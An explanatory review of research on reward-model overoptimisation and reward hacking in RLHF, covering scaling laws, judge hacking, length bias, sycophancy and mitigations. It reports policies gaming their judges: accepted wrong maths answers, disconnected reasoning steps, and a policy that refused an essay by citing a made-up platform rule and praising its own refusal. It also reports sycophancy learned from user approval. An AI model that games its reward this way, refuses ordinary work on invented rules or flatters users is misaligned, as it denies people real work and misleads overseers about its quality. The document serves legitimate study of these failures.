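When Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward only to clips from early in training, some of their Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. A program had compared the clips using the game's own score, so rater error did not cause this. An untrained player loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably held plenty of evidence that losing a point is bad but little that winning one is good. A reward could fit those clips well without rewarding the agent for winning points.

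Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons held back from its training. These show the same kind of behaviour as the training data, but training a system on the learned reward shifts its behaviour towards whatever scores highest, deservedly or not. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of answers correctly but gives top marks to the other 1%, which are bad. Two random answers include a bad one only about 2% of the time, so the model still predicts about 98% of choices. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it is bad is 63%, and with 1,000 answers it is almost certain to be bad.

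Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the learned reward but makes the result worse. Reward hacking is a broader term for earning a high score in any way the designers did not intend.

### Rewards that cannot train a second agent

Most studies judge a learned reward by the performance of the agent that trained alongside it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze the finished reward and used it to train new agents from scratch. With a simulated running robot, they varied how much the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons the same. The original agent performed better when it trained more between rounds, but new agents trained on the resulting reward performed worse.

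The comparisons suggest why. When the original agent practised a lot, nearly all its clips showed good running, so the reward model had little training data from the stage between flailing and running. A new agent has to pass through that stage, whereas earlier versions of the reward had already guided the original agent through it.

McKinney and colleagues call these relearning failures. They matter to a developer who hopes to reuse the reward with a larger network or a better algorithm, but not to one who only wants the original agent. The labels again came from a program, so human error did not cause the failures. However, the effect of extra practice was not clear in the researchers' small grid worlds, and they tested nothing as complex as a chatbot.

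### The true score rises and then falls

Measuring overoptimisation requires a true score at every stage of training, and collecting enough human judgements for that is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

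They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β ln d)

Here α governs the early gains and β governs how soon they turn into losses. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and falls back to zero when d is 4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

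The proxy score kept rising after the gold score began to fall. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gains lasted longer. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance, whatever their size. Using a larger language model did not make the gold score peak earlier, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the downturn. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, half of any gain in the proxy's score is real. The true score then rises more slowly than the proxy's score but never falls. For it to fall, the proxy must become less reliable as behaviour moves away from its training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained only on cases in which longer answers were better, which keeps rewarding length after extra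 length has stopped helping.

The study's main limitation is that its "true" reward was itself a model, so it measured how far a proxy departs from that model without measuring how well that model reflects what people want. Real training also has this second source of error, as when Wen and colleagues' models learned to mislead their raters.

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Leaving out constants,

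largest gain ∝ √min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. While K is small, the model hasn't moved far enough to use everything the comparisons reveal. Once K passes ln M, the comparisons no longer say which of the remaining answers is best, and further optimisation risks following the proxy's errors.

The rule implies steeply diminishing returns to labelling. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the largest gain by only about 11%, and would justify increasing K by 2.3. In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gains, even when random noise had changed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the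 researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. The theory assumes a set of pairs chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover labels collected as the policy changes.

### Benchmark scores and training results

A developer choosing between reward models would like a quick test that predicts how well each will train a policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,865 prompts and checks how accurately its scores predict this. In most of its six areas, which include factuality, maths and safety, the reward model must score a correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

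The benchmark scores predicted performance well in best-of-n sampling. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to problems in maths, coding and other subjects, the quality of their picks correlated at 0.87 with their benchmark scores. The scores were much less predictive in reinforcement learning, tested with 17 reward models. The weakest reward models trained worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained policies of about the same quality. Some high-scoring reward models trained poor policies because they were built from a different line of models than the policy, or had learned from different prompts.

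This difference makes sense because picking from 16 answers means ranking text that the starting model already writes, which is close to what the benchmark tests. Reinforcement learning produces text that the starting model would rarely write. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of downloading that reward model.

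### Larger judges

Many developers now use a language model as the judge and hope that a more capable judge will be harder to fool. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested this on school maths problems, where the true answers are known, so no gold model is needed. Wang trained small language models to get their solutions accepted by a judge that couldn't see the right answer. The table shows a policy with 0.5 billion parameters before training and after 150 steps.

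| Judge | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

Within a family of models, larger judges did less damage, but none measurably improved the policy's maths. Rewarding answers that were actually correct didn't clearly help this small policy either, though it raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5 points. Even the 7-billion-parameter judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong solutions. One of these was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

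Scoring each step separately may not solve this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that learned to write "convincing but disconnected" steps, which have no bearing on the final answer. Larger reward models do seem to help in image and video generation, though, where *RewardDance* (2025) reports less reward hacking as the reward model grew from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters.

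### Judges that reason

Two 2026 studies tested whether a judge should reason in writing before giving its verdict, and reached opposite conclusions. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Policies trained with judges that did not reason ended up with near-perfect scores from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving on the gold judge's scores as well.

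When the researchers read the answers, they found that one of the successful policies had refused to write an essay on habits that lead to success, citing a made-up platform rule against writing essays. It then added a marker to suggest that the answer had ended, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct. Almost any lay rater would have seen that there was no essay, but the gold judge kept giving such answers high marks even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, this 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6% for creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

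The static test did not predict this result. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge used to train this policy agreed with the gold judge slightly less often than a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did, yet its policy earned far higher gold marks.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a gold judge for story writing on votes on Reddit stories, then trained smaller judges on its labels. Reasoning judges predicted the gold judge's choices better at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with judges that answered directly reached a higher peak rating. The average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 67% of the time. In a separate test, a reasoning judge produced a better policy at 79% accuracy than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82%.

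The two results may both reflect how closely the training judge resembled the gold judge. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge answered directly, as did their best training judges. Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasoned, and their best training judges had learned from its written reasoning. Reasoning judges that had not seen that reasoning led to the same hacking as judges that didn't reason. Some of the top-scoring policies' success may therefore come from weaknesses that their training judges shared with the gold judge.

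Other results from the story study support this. When a different model compared the best stories from the two kinds of policy, stories from policies trained with direct-answer judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of the winning policy's stories began with the same line. The study included no human evaluation of the stories.

### Length, from label to behaviour

Human raters slightly prefer longer answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a "consistent but modest" preference for length in human data, and concluded that length alone could not separate chosen answers from rejected ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), citing Singhal and colleagues' *A Long Way to Go* (2023), reports that the same bias appears across preference datasets and lets reward models learn length as a stand-in for quality.

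A reward model's bias towards longer answers can look harmless too. *PIKA* (2025) used a reward model to score five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest of the five was chosen 31% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, which the researchers called mild.

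Optimisation can turn a mild correlation into a substantial unintended change. If answer length and reward score were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.31, picking the highest-scoring of five answers would raise the average length by 0.36 standard deviations. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 would raise it by one standard deviation.

Policies produce longer answers after training. Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based on length alone could reproduce most of the improvement from RLHF in the settings they studied. Gao and colleagues mention that, in their other experiments, very long answers were a real problem when a short one would have been better. But length rarely explains all of the improvement, and most of the improvement in Stiennon and colleagues' summaries remained after correcting for length.

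Replacing comparisons with expert rubrics doesn't necessarily help. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which answers also grew longer when optimised against rubrics. Criteria that rewarded including something carried 90% of the rubrics' weight, and longer answers met more of them.

Newer reward models may have the opposite fault. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on maths solutions, some of which a language model had rewritten to be two to three times longer. A model that ignored length would be equally accurate whether the correct solution was the shorter or the longer one.

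| Reward model | Accuracy, correct solution short | Accuracy, correct solution long | The same after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% and 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% and 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% and 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% and 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% and 69.8% |

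DeBERTa, an older type of model, strongly favoured long solutions. The other four did better when the correct solution was short. Their developers may have overcorrected for length. But padding could also make a correct solution harder to follow, so part of the preference for short solutions may be reasonable.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, seems to arise in the same way. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimising against such a reward model increased some forms of sycophancy. In 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution* still listed a systematic preference for sycophantic answers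 as a known bias of human annotators.

The bias towards agreeing with the user is harder to measure than the bias towards length, because agreement is correct when the user is right. It is also harder for lay raters to resist. They can see when an answer is too long, but a rater who shares the user's mistake will judge an answer that repeats it to be accurate.

The problem reached a mass product with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it made the model too sycophantic. In an account published on 2 May 2025, OpenAI said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward, and that these can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small live trial seemed to like it. But the trial measured approval, as the clicks did, so it was unlikely to reveal sycophancy.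 None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured it either. OpenAI also said it had been wrong to overrule its expert testers.

In another case that month, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a second-place score for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a leaderboard where members of the public vote between two anonymous answers. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version had been customised for human preference, and published some of that version's winning answers, many of which were long, chatty and full of emoji. When the downloadable version joined the leaderboard, it ranked around 32nd.

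The gap between second and 32nd place shows how far tuning can move a model in a popular vote. It doesn't show that the tuned version was worse, since many voters may have enjoyed its answers. Meta did not publish how it trained that version, so outsiders can't tell whether a reward model fitted to similar votes caused the gap.

### Fresh labels and limits on drift

Collecting new comparisons during training is the remedy that Christiano and colleagues drew from Pong. When an agent finds behaviour that the reward model overrates, clips of it reach the raters, who can mark it down. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model at each, the final gold score rises by

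βd ln k

Two stages add 0.69βd, four add 1.39βd and eight add 2.08βd, so each further gain of the same size requires twice as many stages. These figures are calculated, not measured, and assume that α and β stay constant. Fresh labels also correct only errors that raters can recognise. If raters like flattery, they will favour it again in a new round of labelling.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model has had mixed results. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping early. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved, with or without the penalty, though they warned that this could depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty did not prevent reward hacking in models trained against judges that didn't reason. In Raychev and colleagues' story experiments, weakening the penalty raised the peak gold rating from under 400 to over 1,100.

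These results are compatible, because the penalty limits all change, good or bad. A strong penalty needlessly limits improvement while the learned reward is still a good guide to quality, and only slows the damage once the reward has become a bad one. To set the penalty well, a developer needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the reward being optimised.

### Correcting for length and averaging several models

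In *One Bias After Another*, correcting for length largely closed the accuracy gap between short and long solutions for the two Qwen-based models and AllenAI's, with almost no adverse effect. But it left DeBERTa's accuracy slightly below chance on both, which suggests that the model had been relying on length and had learned little else that distinguishes correct solutions.

A less biased reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) added a length correction to methods like DPO. The correction did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* offers the explanation that a reward model relies on several flawed signs of quality, so when training can no longer raise the reward through one, it will rely more on the others. For example, a developer who penalises length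 may get short answers that flatter the user.

Averaging an ensemble of reward models reduces errors that the models don't share. In one of McKinney and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent had to stay in the inner of two rooms. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, so the comparisons contained little information about it, and single networks sometimes gave parts of it a high reward by accident. New agents trained on a single network's reward often did much worse than the originals. Every new agent trained on the average of five networks did at least as well as the originals. If one network in five wrongly gives a place 10 points and the others give it none, the average is only 2, which may be too little to attract the agent.

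However, five networks trained on the same crowd's labels will all learn the crowd's habits. If raters favour long or agreeable answers, every network will probably favour them too, and averaging won't remove that preference. Aouad and colleagues cite a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".
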